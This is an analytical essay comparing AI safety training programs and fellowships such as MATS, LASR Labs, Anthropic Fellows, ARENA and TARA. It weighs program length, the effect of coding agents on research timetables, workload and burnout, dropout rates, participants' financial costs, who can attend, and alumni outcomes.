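LASR Labs has the best evidence that three months can be enough for a main-conference paper. It says its recent work includes three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of them an oral presentation. Elsewhere, it says that half of its spring 2025 papers were accepted. If those are the same three papers, the group wrote about six in total, and one different reviewing decision would have changed the acceptance rate to a third or two-thirds.

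LASR's teams can do this partly because they choose from projects others have already proposed, and partly because three or four people work full-time on each paper. One person can run experiments while another writes, and if an idea fails, only some of the team may have lost a week of work. A fellow working alone on their own question doesn't have these advantages.

LASR also chooses its projects knowing that a team has to submit a paper at the end. This must rule out some questions that would take longer, even if they are important.

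### The 2024 MATS extension

The MATS report on the extension to its ten-week winter program of 2023–24 gives the most detailed account of what happens after three months. The extension ran for four months, from 1 April to 25 July 2024, though fellows could start later. Fifty people applied and 36 got in. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, independent funding, and a research plan that former fellows and other contractors had judged good.

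About 45% of the group worked in London, 11% in Berkeley and the rest remotely. They had fewer events than in the main program and usually saw less of their mentor, but MATS offered everyone a research manager. All 36 worked full-time and none dropped out.

Three-quarters of the 36 fellows published their research as a paper, a forum post or code. MATS also gives a figure of 57% for papers accepted at a conference, but defines it in two ways. In the report's summary, it is the share of fellows with published work who had a paper accepted, which would be about 15 people, or 43% of all fellows. Later in the report, it is the share of all fellows who had published a peer-reviewed paper, which would be 20 or 21 people. Some of these could be workshop papers, since MATS mentions an ICML workshop as one of the group's main deadlines.

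Almost all the fellows had applied for the extension to continue their research. They generally felt that they had only begun to build momentum during the ten weeks and were far from publishable results. They described the main program as a time to get to know the field and start a project, and the extension as the time to finish the experiments and write them up. Many said the extension was often the only place where they produced work that others could easily judge.

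MATS based these findings on 16 replies to a survey at the end of the extension, mostly from people in London, and on 18 replies to a survey and interviews about five months later. It also drew on discussions with its staff. At most half of the group answered either survey, and MATS acknowledges that those who replied may not represent the rest.

The people in the extension were also a selected group. Fellows who had finished a paper in ten weeks or decided against a research career had less reason to apply, and MATS chose the applicants with the best plans and the support of a mentor. Their experience shows that ten weeks was too short for many good projects, but not how many of the program's other fellows needed more time. The 14 rejected applicants' publications over the same months would be a useful comparison because they had also wanted to continue, though their plans may have been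 weaker.

The extension may also have been longer than some projects needed. The NeurIPS deadline was 22 May, just over seven weeks after the extension began. A fellow who submitted a paper at the deadline would have done about 17 weeks of full-time research, including the main program. MATS says such deadlines were important milestones, but it does not say how many fellows met this one.

A quarter of the group had published nothing, even though they could have worked for about 26 weeks in total. Equal shares of fellows had done less than they planned, about as much, and more. Some had trouble with motivation and productivity, and some felt isolated without the main program's events. Others lost time in ways a longer program wouldn't prevent. In one case, new fellows extending a former fellow's research had not been put in touch with that person, and MATS thinks an early introduction could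 have saved them several weeks.

MATS also found that fellows tended to focus on the next practical task and neglect the schedule, which is partly why it considered tying milestones to conference deadlines. Extra months could worsen this problem, because a fellow with four months left can easily put off deciding which experiments the paper needs.

### Is three months too short?

MATS has since moved further towards long projects. Its extensions now last 6 to 12 months instead of 4, and in 2026 it announced the MATS Residency, which supports experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months.

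MATS argues that some AI safety problems often take years of concentrated work. Its examples include overseeing AI systems that produce more work than people can review, and building safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It also wants residents to be able to take risks on projects that might have unconventional results.

On this view, a short program affects which projects people start as well as whether they finish them. A fellow who has to present something in twelve weeks has good reason to choose a question that is certain to produce a result by then. If every fellow does this, the field will get many small papers and few attempts at its hardest problems. More efficient management wouldn't help much, because the fellows would already be finishing their projects on time but would have chosen the wrong ones.

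The Residency will take up to 30 people a year in three tracks. The Bridge track is for established researchers moving into AI safety from neighbouring fields. The Anchor track offers a two-year research post as an alternative to a doctorate or postdoctoral job. The Incubation track is for people starting a new research agenda or organisation. The first residents will begin in early 2027, so the program has no results yet.

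MATS says the Bridge track is unsuitable for people new to research, and it expects all residents to already have a substantial body of work. Its case is therefore for long projects by experienced researchers. A beginner given two years might spend most of the first year on a bad question, and stepping in would be harder than in a program with a deadline every few weeks.

LASR's papers show that a team can take a well-prepared project to a leading conference in three months. MATS's argument that three months is too short is about work that nobody can prepare in advance, perhaps because it isn't yet clear what would count as an answer. Both can be right, so someone choosing a program has to decide which kind of project they want to do.

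MATS reports that the more than 630 researchers it has supported have coauthored over 215 papers, or about one for every three people. These figures don't establish how long a project takes to finish, because the papers can't be divided between the main phase, the extension and later jobs. Fellows often share a paper, recent fellows may not have finished theirs, and some of the papers probably date from long after the program.

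### Anthropic's change from six months to four

Anthropic shortened its program while MATS was lengthening its extensions. Anthropic planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows, who would start in March 2025 and work 40 hours a week for six months. It aimed for each fellow to be first or joint first author of a research paper. MATS's 2024 fellows also had almost exactly six months if they completed both the main program and the extension.

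| Anthropic cohort | Planned length |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 6 months |
| October 2025 | About 2 months, with a possible 4 more |
| May and July 2026 | 4 months, with a possible extension |
| January 2027 | 4 months |

For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic made the last four months of the fellowship depend on how well the collaboration was going. In mid-December, about two months after fellows had started meeting mentors, it would decide who could continue until April. Because Anthropic still preferred applicants who could stay for the full six months, this was effectively a six-month program with an early checkpoint, when it could stop supporting a project that wasn't working.

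The next change, to four months for everyone, is harder to explain. Anthropic gave no reason when it advertised the 2026 cohorts. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, says the program had been so successful that Anthropic now runs four-month cohorts several times a year. Success could explain why Anthropic wanted more fellows, but it could have run more six-month cohorts and let them overlap. The cohorts that started in May and July 2026 overlapped by about two months.

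Capacity is still a plausible reason for choosing four months over six. If Anthropic can support a fixed number of fellows at once, four-month stays let it take three people a year in each place instead of two. It may also have found that most good projects were nearly done after four months, or that better coding agents had made the extra two months unnecessary. These are guesses, and each would have a different implication for other programs. For instance, if Anthropic wanted to see more potential employees, its decision would not be evidence of how long research takes.

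The publication figures don't show whether the shorter program worked as well. Rumage attributes the figure of more than 80% to the first cohort, which had six months. Anthropic's advertisement for the 2026 cohorts applied it to "previous cohorts", but later wording on the University of Chicago page limits it to one earlier cohort. In a group of 10 to 15, more than 80% would be between 9 and 13 people.

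By autumn 2026, Anthropic was reporting that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows had published work. This doesn't establish that cutting two months kept some fellows from finishing papers, because the newer figure may include people who were still in the program or whose papers weren't out yet. The earlier figure also counted fellows who had produced a paper, which is easier than publishing one. To compare the two lengths fairly, Anthropic would need to report the share of fellows in each cohort who had published a paper within a fixed time of starting, such as a year.

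Anthropic's fellows also get an unusual amount of help finishing their projects. Mentors pitch projects, as they do in the Anthropic stream at MATS, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentors. Each fellow has about $15,000 a month for computing, compared with $8,000 at MATS in autumn 2026. A larger budget can shorten a project by letting a fellow run experiments in parallel.

### How coding agents change the timetable

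Almost all of these records come from 2024 and 2025, and AI systems now do much more of the work in a typical machine learning project. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) describes giving a coding agent a few papers to start from and a general outline of the research process. After a few hours on a machine with GPUs, the agent could produce a plausible workshop submission. It did every stage that a fellow would, from coming up with an idea and searching the literature to running experiments and writing up.

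Raffel, a machine learning researcher, was reporting personal trials and didn't measure how much time agents save on a project that a person directs. But the trials are enough to weaken workshop papers as evidence about a program. In 2024, an accepted workshop paper was decent evidence that a fellow could carry out a small piece of research. A participant could now get one accepted after a three-week project, or even a one-week capstone, while learning very little. If TARA's next report shows many more publications than its pilot, the organisers will need another way to tell whether the participants have become better researchers.

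Main-conference papers may also become a poorer measure. Raffel reports that NeurIPS received about 40,000 submissions in 2026, up from about 20,000 the year before, and sees this as an indirect sign that AI is speeding up research. Acceptance has always been a noisy guide to which papers will matter, and Raffel worries that it could soon be almost uninformative. Raffel suggests, among other things, a conference that invites people whose work has proved important about a year after publication. Programs could judge their projects in a similar way, though they would have to wait longer for results.

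Coding agents speed up only some parts of a research project. A two-day training run still takes two days when an agent wrote the code. A fellow who meets their mentor on Mondays may have to wait until Monday to hear that an experiment was misconceived, and conference deadlines stay the same. When agents cut the time spent writing code from a week to an afternoon, these delays can come to take up most of the project's time.

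Fellows are in the program partly to learn how to choose questions and judge results, so cutting the time they spend on these tasks would also cut their training. A program could finish far more papers by leaving these decisions to AI agents, but it would lose its main reason for lasting three months.

So far, organisers have mostly kept their programs the same length. LASR Labs is keeping its program at 13 weeks for winter 2027, and its call for applicants recommends the program to people who want the rigour that a full-time team can bring to a paper, a reason it didn't give in the previous call. Anthropic is staying at four months, but MATS is going back from ten weeks to twelve.

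This suggests that organisers expect fellows to use the time they save on better or more ambitious projects. Alternatively, organisers may not have adjusted yet, since they fix dates, offices and funding many months in advance. No program appears to have published a comparison of similar projects done with and without agents. LASR has run the same format for several years, so it could make a rough comparison by checking its records for when each team got its first usable result.

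### How long a first project should be

Most programs give newcomers one project and as much time as the program allows. Nanda (2025), in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, recommends starting with several much smaller projects. After at most a month on the basics, a beginner would spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then move on to sprints of one or two weeks. If a sprint was going well, they would extend it into a longer project.

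Nanda advises beginners not to worry about research taste at first, because people learn fastest where they get feedback fastest, and feedback on the choice of question comes slowly. They can get a question from a mentor or make a small extension to an existing paper, and leave choosing ideas and writing papers until later. After each small project, they should spend at least an hour going over what worked and what they would do differently.

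Nanda also advises beginners to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and says it's fine to pick another problem after two or three dead ends. But researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is happening and what their plan is, which Nanda considers normal. By that estimate, a fellow who still seems confused in the sixth week of a twelve-week program isn't necessarily behind.

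Someone who followed this advice full-time would begin their first sprint after about six to eight weeks, leaving only four to six weeks of a twelve-week fellowship for anything longer. Nanda's own MATS stream avoids this problem by putting the training and a two-week sprint before the main program. Other fellows would need to do the small projects before they arrive, perhaps at a bootcamp, where a one-week capstone is about the right length.

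The advice may not apply to every kind of research. Nanda describes interpretability as unusually easy to learn alone, partly because it needs little computing and gives quick feedback. A beginner can test an idea about a small language model in a day. Surveying the public or training a large model takes longer, and a policy researcher might need a week just to learn the current law. In these areas, a first project may need to last several weeks to teach anything about doing research.

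Leaving the write-up until later also has a drawback. A LASR team goes through the whole process once, including the last few weeks, when the team discovers which experiments it should have run. Someone who spends the same three months on small projects might choose ten questions and never find this out. They would probably be better at exploring but have less to show a program that asks for finished work. For people who haven't yet decided whether they like research, Nanda suggests something even shorter. Many newcomers who apply to the MATS stream try a small project over a weekend, which Nanda expects to tell them more about their fit than a lot of reading would.

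## What intensity costs

People in an intensive program can fall behind, wear themselves out or leave. Whether they fall behind depends on how much new material they get each day and how much free time they have to catch up. How tired they get depends mainly on their total hours per week, including any job or travel. People leave for many reasons, and one is more likely to come up during a longer program.

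### Falling behind

ARENA starts a new topic on most days, and later topics often build on earlier ones. A participant who had flu on the Monday and Tuesday of the interpretability week would miss about 12 hours of work. Working an extra hour and a half each evening, they would need eight evenings to catch up, and by then the course would have moved on to reinforcement learning.

A TARA participant who misses a Saturday loses 7.5 hours. At the same hour and a half an evening, they can make it up in five evenings, before the next session. They have time to do this because the program takes up few hours of their week. Adding weeks to a full-time course would help participants catch up only if the organisers left some of the added time empty.

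This is consistent with the complaints from ARENA's eighth run about rushed lectures, half-finished interpretability material and too little time to catch up. ARENA also heard that some exercise sets in its new chapter on alignment science took longer than a day.

The same participants rated their overall enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10, and ten of the 26 gave it a 10. Several found the interpretability week more intense than the others, yet nine people chose it as their favourite part, more than chose any other. Only one person chose evaluations, which participants thought was the easiest material to learn alone. People may like being challenged, or interpretability may just be more interesting. The 8.8 is poor evidence that the pace was right, because someone can love a week and still not learn half of what it covered.

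A slow schedule doesn't remove the difficulty of the material. Of the 19 people who completed the TARA pilot, 15 were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety afterward, but one was less motivated and mainly blamed the difficulty of the curriculum.

### The Finnish bootcamp

The organisers of the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp have given an unusually frank account of how they dealt with overload while the course was running. Vili, a mathematics doctoral student who had been through ARENA, taught the course. Dmitrii, an undergraduate, was supposed to handle everything else. They decided on 13 May 2025 to go ahead and started on 16 June, at first without salaries.

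About 80 people applied, and the organisers shortlisted 25 for an interview and a coding test. They asked candidates what else they would be doing during the program, and took willingness to pay for a flight to Finland as a sign of commitment. All 13 people who got an offer accepted.

Vili had found the ARENA material strenuous and hesitated for a long time about allowing part-time study. The organisers later called allowing it "100% the right choice", because they would have lost talented people if they had insisted on full-time study. About half the group studied part-time, and Vili met each part-time participant to agree on a lighter selection of the material.

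The recap day after each block gave the timetable some slack. Vili was also online for three or four hours a day to answer questions, although participants' time zones differed by up to 16 hours.

Even so, Vili found several participants very stressed throughout the program. They relaxed noticeably after a short conversation to make sure everything was fine. Vili sometimes also cut the agreed workload a little, thinking this was much better than having someone quit.

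A short chat can't reduce anyone's workload, so the workload was probably only part of the problem. Participants rarely worked in pairs. The organisers dropped their ideas for online social events because they doubted that anyone wanted more screen time after eight hours of study. They introduced coffee chats halfway through, but these soon stopped. Someone studying alone at home can easily believe that everyone else is keeping up. The organisers don't say which track the stressed participants were on, so it's unclear from their account whether full-time hours made the stress worse.

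After the five weeks of remote study, participants had five days in Finland to complete a project. The organisers kept the evening events voluntary to give people some time to themselves. Just before the fourth day, the prepaid computing credit ran out, and several participants lost overnight runs and some data. They recovered most of the work by running extra machines in parallel. Losing a night matters much more in a five-day project, where it is a fifth of the schedule, than in a twelve-week fellowship.

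*Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reports that 8% of participants dropped out, which is one person if all 13 started. The organisers had aimed to keep the dropout rate to 33% or less, which people who had run similar programs told them would be respectable. Average satisfaction was 9 out of 10, against a target of 8.

The check-ins and lighter workloads may well have kept participants from dropping out. But the organisers had also chosen people who seemed likely to finish, and nobody knows how many would have left without the help. Providing it also added to the strain on the organisers, who both had other commitments and found the work very stressful. They admit that Vili would have backed out if the real workload had been clear from the start.

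### How long people work

Full-time programs mostly advertise or imply a 40-hour week, but some fellows work far longer. A fellow in MATS's winter 2026 program thought most of the others were working 10 to 12 hours each weekday, plus some time at weekends. Over twelve weeks, the weekdays alone would come to 600 to 720 hours, compared with the nominal 480. This is one person's impression of other people's hours, and it may be too high because fellows who work late mostly see others who work late.

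That fellow found the hours surprisingly sustainable. MATS had lunch and dinner delivered, and its staff dealt with almost any practical problem, so fellows had few chores. This support makes long hours easier to bear, but fellows can also end up working during the time they save on cooking.

MATS doesn't seem to require such hours. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS based its winter 2023–24 stipend on a 40-hour week and that the program included a workshop on preventing and managing burnout. But fellows have only about three months to impress a mentor whose reference could matter for years, which is why the winter 2026 fellow advised newcomers to work as hard as they could. Fellowships may therefore be intense partly because they are short.

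The extra hours may not produce much. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2015) analysed records of British munitions workers, most of them women, during the First World War. Up to about 49 hours a week, their output rose in proportion to their hours. Beyond that, each additional hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. Output was also lower when they had no day of rest.

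If the same threshold applied to research, a fellow working 60 hours a week would be well past it, while an ARENA participant would be below it. Part-time participants could be past it too. Someone who added TARA's 11 hours a week to a 40-hour job worked 51 hours and had only one full day off. By this measure, a full-time bootcamp can be the lighter option for someone who can take leave from work.

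There are good reasons not to take the threshold literally. Munitions workers did repetitive physical tasks with countable output, but research output is much harder to count, and an idea someone has on a Sunday can be worth more than the previous week's work. Researchers might tire sooner than machine workers, or last longer when they have chosen the problem themselves. Pencavel also measured production, whereas bootcamp participants are there to learn. The study gives reason to doubt that a 60-hour week produces 50% more than a 40-hour one, but it doesn't show how many hours a fellow should work.

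Program hours also leave out some causes of fatigue. ARENA housed the participants in its eighth run 40 minutes from the office. Over 25 working days, commuting would take about 33 hours, roughly as long as a full week of ARENA's lessons and exercises. There were also heatwaves during the run, and people slept badly in rooms without air conditioning. ARENA now plans to require air conditioning in summer and to give more weight to distance when it chooses housing. These changes might reduce fatigue more than changing the timetable would.

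### Burnout after the first few weeks

A five-week program can end before participants feel the effects of overwork. Fellows in MATS's 2024 extension had up to four more months to feel them, and some struggled with motivation or isolation. MATS reports that they advised later fellows to plan a work schedule before starting and to treat the extension as "a marathon rather than a sprint". They also warned against withdrawing from other people to be more productive.

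People can burn out for reasons other than long hours. A participant in the Generator Residency, a summer program at Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, saw a fair amount of burnout there (*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, 2026). One resident arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but quickly burned out and moved back towards a more conventional career.

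Workload alone didn't seem to explain this case. The resident already found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and people in the Bay Area talked about AI safety at lunch, at home and at parties. A senior program manager suggested to the writer that people can burn out without working the longest hours, because it feels hard to justify stopping when the stakes seem high.

Time with colleagues is one of the main attractions of residential programs. ARENA's participants rated the value of being in their shared London office at 9.4 out of 10, and they especially liked the conversations over lunch and dinner. But these conversations could become wearing over a whole summer, particularly for someone who also lives with colleagues. Even in five weeks, four participants found the office so crowded that it affected their concentration.

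A 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team, discussed on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, covered people working on AI risk, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Among those who answered, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological challenges. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

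People who are struggling may be more likely to answer such a survey, and "some experience" of burnout could mean anything from a bad month to a breakdown. The survey also wasn't of fellows. Still, it suggests that many people will keep feeling this strain after a program ends, so a fellowship that gets them used to working every evening could be teaching them a bad habit.

One argument for accepting the risk is that some people may be good enough for a job in the field only if they work 60 hours a week. If AI is advancing quickly, a year or two of their work might be worth a high chance of burnout later. The argument is weaker for training programs because most of the benefit comes from work done in the years afterwards, and someone who burns out in the tenth week of a fellowship hasn't yet done most of that work.

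### Dropping out

Few participants leave early in the programs that report how many do. The last column of the table divides total weeks of participation by the number of people who left early, assuming everyone attended for the full length.

| Program | Started | Left | Share | Weeks of participation per departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, eighth run (5 weeks, full-time) | 27 | 1 | 4% | 135 |
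| Finnish bootcamp (6 weeks, mixed) | 13 | 1 | 8% | 78 |
| TARA pilot (14 weeks, part-time) | 21 | 2 | 10% | 147 |
| MATS extension, 2024 (about 16 weeks, full-time) | 36 | 0 | 0% | None in about 590 |

TARA lost more than twice the share of participants that ARENA did, but it ran for 14 weeks and ARENA for five, so they lost people at about the same rate per week. This fits the idea that people leave when something comes up in their lives, which is more likely during a longer program, whatever the weekly hours.

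The numbers are too small to establish this. ARENA and TARA together had 48 participants, three of whom left. If those three had been chosen at random from the 48, there would be about a 40% chance that two or more were at TARA. Even the MATS result leaves room for doubt, since a program that lost 8% of its fellows on average would lose none in about one in 20 groups of 36 fellows.

Online courses have reported larger losses. In BlueDot's June 2024 course, which Jones reviewed, about a third of participants missed the eighth session. BlueDot does not appear to have published a newer figure. This one also measures something different, because a person who misses one session may return for the next. As attendance fell, BlueDot had to disband some discussion groups and move their members to others, which frustrated people who had kept attending.

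Newer figures are also missing for TARA, which cited the pilot's 90% completion rate when it advertised its first round of 2026. The 2026 rounds would be a much better test because they are larger and spread over more cities.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of hours because these programs differ in many other ways, including how they selected participants. ARENA screened applicants with a coding test and interviews, while TARA relied on written applications. Everyone in the MATS extension had already finished ten weeks of research and applied to do more, so the people most likely to quit had probably already left.

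Money also gives participants a reason to stay. TARA's participants had their bond at stake, fellows in the MATS extension had grants to live on, and ARENA covers housing and meals. Someone who stops attending a free online course loses no money and might not have to tell anyone. Attending in person also makes leaving harder, since a participant who quits ARENA has to pack, say goodbye to a partner and find somewhere else to stay.

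Most of the dropouts from a residential program may leave before the first day. ARENA selected 35 people for its eighth run, and eight could not attend because of personal circumstances. (The same report elsewhere gives the number of offers as 30.) Counting from selection, nine of the 35 (26%) did not complete the course, compared with 10% at TARA. People who can't spend five weeks in London find this out before the course starts, while people who can't commit to 14 Saturdays may not find out until the ninth week.

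Students' circumstances can greatly affect whether they finish. At American universities, 67.1% of students who began full-time in 2019 had earned a credential within six years, compared with 34.1% of those who began part-time, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center. Part of this gap exists because a student taking half the usual load would need eight years to finish a four-year degree. But 51.7% of the part-time group had stopped studying, about twice the share of the full-time group.

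Ithaka S+R's *Part Time, Full Potential* attributes the difference in completion between part-time and full-time students to causes such as financial strain, competing obligations and limited student aid. Many people study part-time because of the same pressures that later make them stop, so a higher dropout rate in a part-time program would be weak evidence against the schedule itself. Degree completion rates can't be used to predict TARA's, because a degree takes far longer.

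Attendance can also fall without anyone formally leaving. Nobody dropped out of the MATS extension, but 17% of the fellows who signed up for the London office spent little or no time there. They may have worked well at home, but if they hadn't, the dropout count wouldn't have shown it.

### Making the load lighter

Recap days are the most direct remedy for falling behind. They take up about one day in six of a full-time course that follows the Finnish pattern, and organisers have to keep new material out of them. Finnish participants who were already behind might have preferred to spend the discussion time on exercises.

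ARENA's optional first week brings people up to a similar level, so fewer should struggle later. But nearly everyone attends it, so for most people it makes the program longer without giving them a rest.

Cutting exercises helps everyone on the course. The organisers of TARA suggested removing the least useful ones and telling participants more clearly how long each exercise should take. These estimates need to be good, because participants who take longer than the stated time may conclude that they are slow when the estimate was wrong. BlueDot found that it had often set the reading times for its technical material too low, and several people thought the 20 hours allowed for a project were too few for anything substantial.

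TARA participants could also miss four Saturdays, more than a quarter of the program, and still get their bond back, which left room for illness, work or a wedding. A five-week bootcamp could hardly let people miss that share of its days without leaving them unable to follow the rest.

Reduced hours suit people who know in advance that they can't manage a full week. But a MATS fellow on the half-time option has half the total hours, so the project has to shrink too. If the fellow and mentor keep the original project, the fellow will have to work evenings and weekends to finish it.

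Other participants discover the problem only after they start, so staff need a way to find out. ARENA already collects daily feedback and is considering letting people book individual sessions with teaching assistants. The Finnish organisers introduced a weekly anonymous survey only halfway through, and came to think that relying on individual conversations alone had given them a biased view. But teachers can't tell from an anonymous survey whose workload to cut, so a program that wants to help individuals needs the conversations too.

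## What participants give up and what they get

An engineer on $150,000 a year earns about $2,880 a week. ARENA covers housing and food but pays no stipend, so the engineer would lose about $14,400 in pay over its five weeks. Twelve weeks at MATS would mean about $34,600 in lost pay, but MATS pays fellows $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, which reduces the loss to about $15,400. On these illustrative figures, which ignore tax, the engineer would lose only about $1,000 more by doing twelve weeks of research at MATS than by taking five weeks of lessons at ARENA.

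The longer program often costs less for people with lower salaries. Someone with weekly pay of *p* gives up 5*p* at ARENA and, after the stipend, 12*p* − $19,200 at MATS. The two are equal when *p* is about $2,740, or roughly $143,000 a year. Below that salary, MATS costs less, and below $83,200 the stipend is more than the lost pay, though participants may owe tax on it.

At TARA, the engineer would keep the whole salary but give up about 143 hours of free time, worth around $10,300 at the engineer's hourly pay of $72. Most people can't work extra paid hours on Saturdays, so this isn't a real loss of income, but participants in a part-time program still give up a substantial amount of free time.

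A student can do better financially because MATS's summer 2027 program runs from 1 June to 20 August, when many students have no classes. If the alternative is a summer job at $20 an hour, the student gives up $9,600 and receives $19,200. Five weeks at ARENA would cost the same student $4,000 in wages, or more if the employer wants someone for the whole summer. A student who gave up a software internship at $50 an hour for MATS would lose $4,800 and might also miss a job offer at the end of the internship.

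Now suppose the engineer has a young child and a partner who also works, and the family needs 15 extra hours of childcare a week, at $25 an hour, while the engineer is away. This adds $1,875 to the cost of ARENA and $4,500 to the cost of MATS. For TARA, childcare could cost $2,800 if the family has to pay for eight hours every Saturday.

| Illustrative person | ARENA, 5 weeks | MATS, 12 weeks | TARA, 14 Saturdays |
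|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on $150,000 | Loses $14,400 | Loses $15,400 | No lost pay; 143 hours |
| Student with a $20-an-hour summer job | Loses $4,000 | Gains $9,600 | No lost pay; 143 hours, mostly in term |
| Engineer with a young child | Loses $16,300 | Loses $19,900 | Pays $2,800; 143 hours |

The parent would probably care more about being away from home for 84 days instead of 35 than about the extra $3,600. MATS says many mentors are open to remote fellows, especially those with family obligations. It also lets a few strong candidates work 20 hours a week for a proportional stipend. If the parent's employer agreed to halve their hours for twelve weeks, they could stay at home, losing $17,300 in pay and receiving a $9,600 stipend. But they would need an unusually strong application and a willing mentor.

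### When a program no longer fits around a job

These calculations assume that every week away costs the same, but the cost jumps when a program is too long to fit into annual leave or a university break. An engineer with three weeks of paid leave could attend ARENA by taking two more weeks unpaid, giving up about $5,800 in pay and a year's holiday. Few employers would hold a job open for three months, so the engineer might have to resign to attend MATS. If finding another job then took three months, the engineer would lose a further $37,500, more than twice the net cost of the fellowship.

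In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a former MATS participant describes making this kind of break. They decided in July to go into AI safety research full-time, applied to every open fellowship and, after several rejections, got into MATS in mid-November. They handed in their notice the following Monday and told their landlady in South Africa they would leave in six weeks. The fellowship went well for them, but they would have had a much harder time had they resigned before getting an offer.

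The risk of resigning from a job depends partly on whether the fellow can get an extension. About 80% of MATS fellows who apply for one now succeed, and MATS arranges their funding. An extension makes a sudden loss of income less likely, but it also adds six to twelve months away from the old career.

Students who do a winter fellowship usually miss a term, which might delay graduation by much more than twelve weeks if a required course runs only once a year. Doctoral students have more control over their time but still depend on their supervisor's goodwill. In MATS's 2024 survey of former fellows, one said that leaving to do unrelated work had slightly hurt their relationship with their supervisor.

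Participants can also give up progress in their existing profession. Another respondent thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. A third would otherwise have spent more time learning to code. These were answers to a question about negative effects, and many respondents reported none.

### Who can't attend

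A program's pay can matter as much as its length in determining who can attend. Someone with no savings might manage twelve weeks at MATS but not five at ARENA, because they need income to cover their rent at home. Someone with savings but little leave might manage ARENA but not MATS.

The occupations of ARENA's participants fit this pattern. Of the 26 who completed the eighth run, eight were doctoral students and eight came from AI safety work or fellowships. Only one was a software engineer when they joined. ARENA says earlier groups included more mid-career engineers, so the format doesn't keep them all out. The change could also come from who heard about the course or from stronger academic applicants.

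Part-time programs exclude different people than full-time programs do. TARA excludes people who work on Saturdays, observe the Sabbath, or live far from a host city. Its organisers choose cities partly by the number and strength of applicants, so a capable person in a smaller city may have no group to join. SPAR and AI Safety Camp avoid this location problem by running online.

Visa problems can rule out a program regardless of its length. MATS arranges J-1 visas for fellows in Berkeley but offers no visa support for London. LASR Labs, also in London, does help with visas. During MATS's 2024 extension, when fellows could choose where to work, almost half worked remotely, mainly for visa-related and personal reasons. Some would presumably have struggled to attend a fully in-person program for another four months.

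There is little direct evidence from people who turned down a place. ARENA says personal circumstances kept eight of the people it selected from attending its eighth run, but doesn't say what those circumstances were. They could include being unable to get leave, having a sick parent or having found a job. ARENA could ask each of them in one email whether they could have attended a three-week version.

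People who never apply are harder to find. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and others had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and fellowships alongside full-time work. One said that even multi-day in-person work tests were hard for people who lived far away or had other commitments. The interviewees had all kept trying, so this sample also leaves out people who considered the sacrifices and gave up.

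MATS's 2024 survey has the same limitation, because everyone who answered had been able to attend on the stipend they got. Its finding that 30% of respondents would have attended for no stipend is therefore weak evidence that MATS could save money by paying less. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24 after feedback from alumni. The winter 2027 stipend works out at $40 an hour again.

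### The cost of doing several programs

Organisers often describe bootcamps as preparation for fellowships. The engineer in the example would lose about $29,800 by attending both ARENA and MATS. Someone who finished ARENA on 26 June 2026 and then got into MATS's winter program would start on 19 January 2027, almost 30 weeks later. If they had resigned to attend ARENA and didn't work in between, they would lose about another $85,000 during the wait.

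If the bootcamp is short enough to fit into leave, they could avoid most of that loss by returning to work afterwards and resigning only once a fellowship makes an offer. Someone whose employer refuses the leave has to either skip the bootcamp or face a long wait without pay.

Attending ARENA's October–November run would shorten the wait to less than 11 weeks, but applications for the winter MATS program closed on 6 September, before ARENA began. Applicants could mention their place at ARENA but couldn't yet show what they had learned. They might also have to complete MATS's assessments and interviews during the bootcamp. For some research areas, these include a coding test of three to five hours.

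Participants also can't count on getting into the next program. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 program and 126 (5.7%) received offers. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the applicants had applied before. Someone who plans to do a bootcamp and then a fellowship may therefore do only the bootcamp, or spend a year or more reapplying.

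In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the public profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so about 13 must have done both. At MATS, 15.1% had previously done another fellowship and 6.9% did one later. At ERA, 9.5% had done one before and 20.2% did one later, which suggests that some people use ERA as a step towards other programs.

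Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% went on to another fellowship, since all nine programs were meant for people who could move directly into a job. A commenter replied that some people may need about six months of funding and mentorship to change careers, and two fellowships in a row provide that. Both views are plausible. A single six-month program would avoid the gap between fellowships and the second round of applications, but it would commit people to six months when they might have needed only three.

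These figures probably underestimate how often people combine programs. Clay relied on LinkedIn, where people are less likely to list a shorter or less selective course once they have done a prestigious fellowship. The order of programs can also matter. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey, who had since gained machine learning skills through ARENA, would have preferred to do MATS a year later.

### What alumni go on to do

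Most programs report that a majority of their alumni find work or further training in AI safety, but the programs count different outcomes at different times.

| Program | People counted | Time of count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | Alumni of previous groups; number not published | Reported in 2026 | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security |
| MATS | Alumni from before 2026; number of people checked not published | Reported in 2026 | 75% now work in AI alignment, transparency and security |
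| MATS extension, 2024 | 18 of 36 fellows | December 2024, about 5 months after it ended | 61% working full-time on AI safety; 17% without a job |
| TARA, 2025 | 15 of 19 graduates | Within a year | 9 (60%) got an AI safety role or a fellowship |
| ARENA, eighth run | 26 of 26 who completed | Last day, June 2026 | 6 (23%) had confirmed jobs in AI safety |

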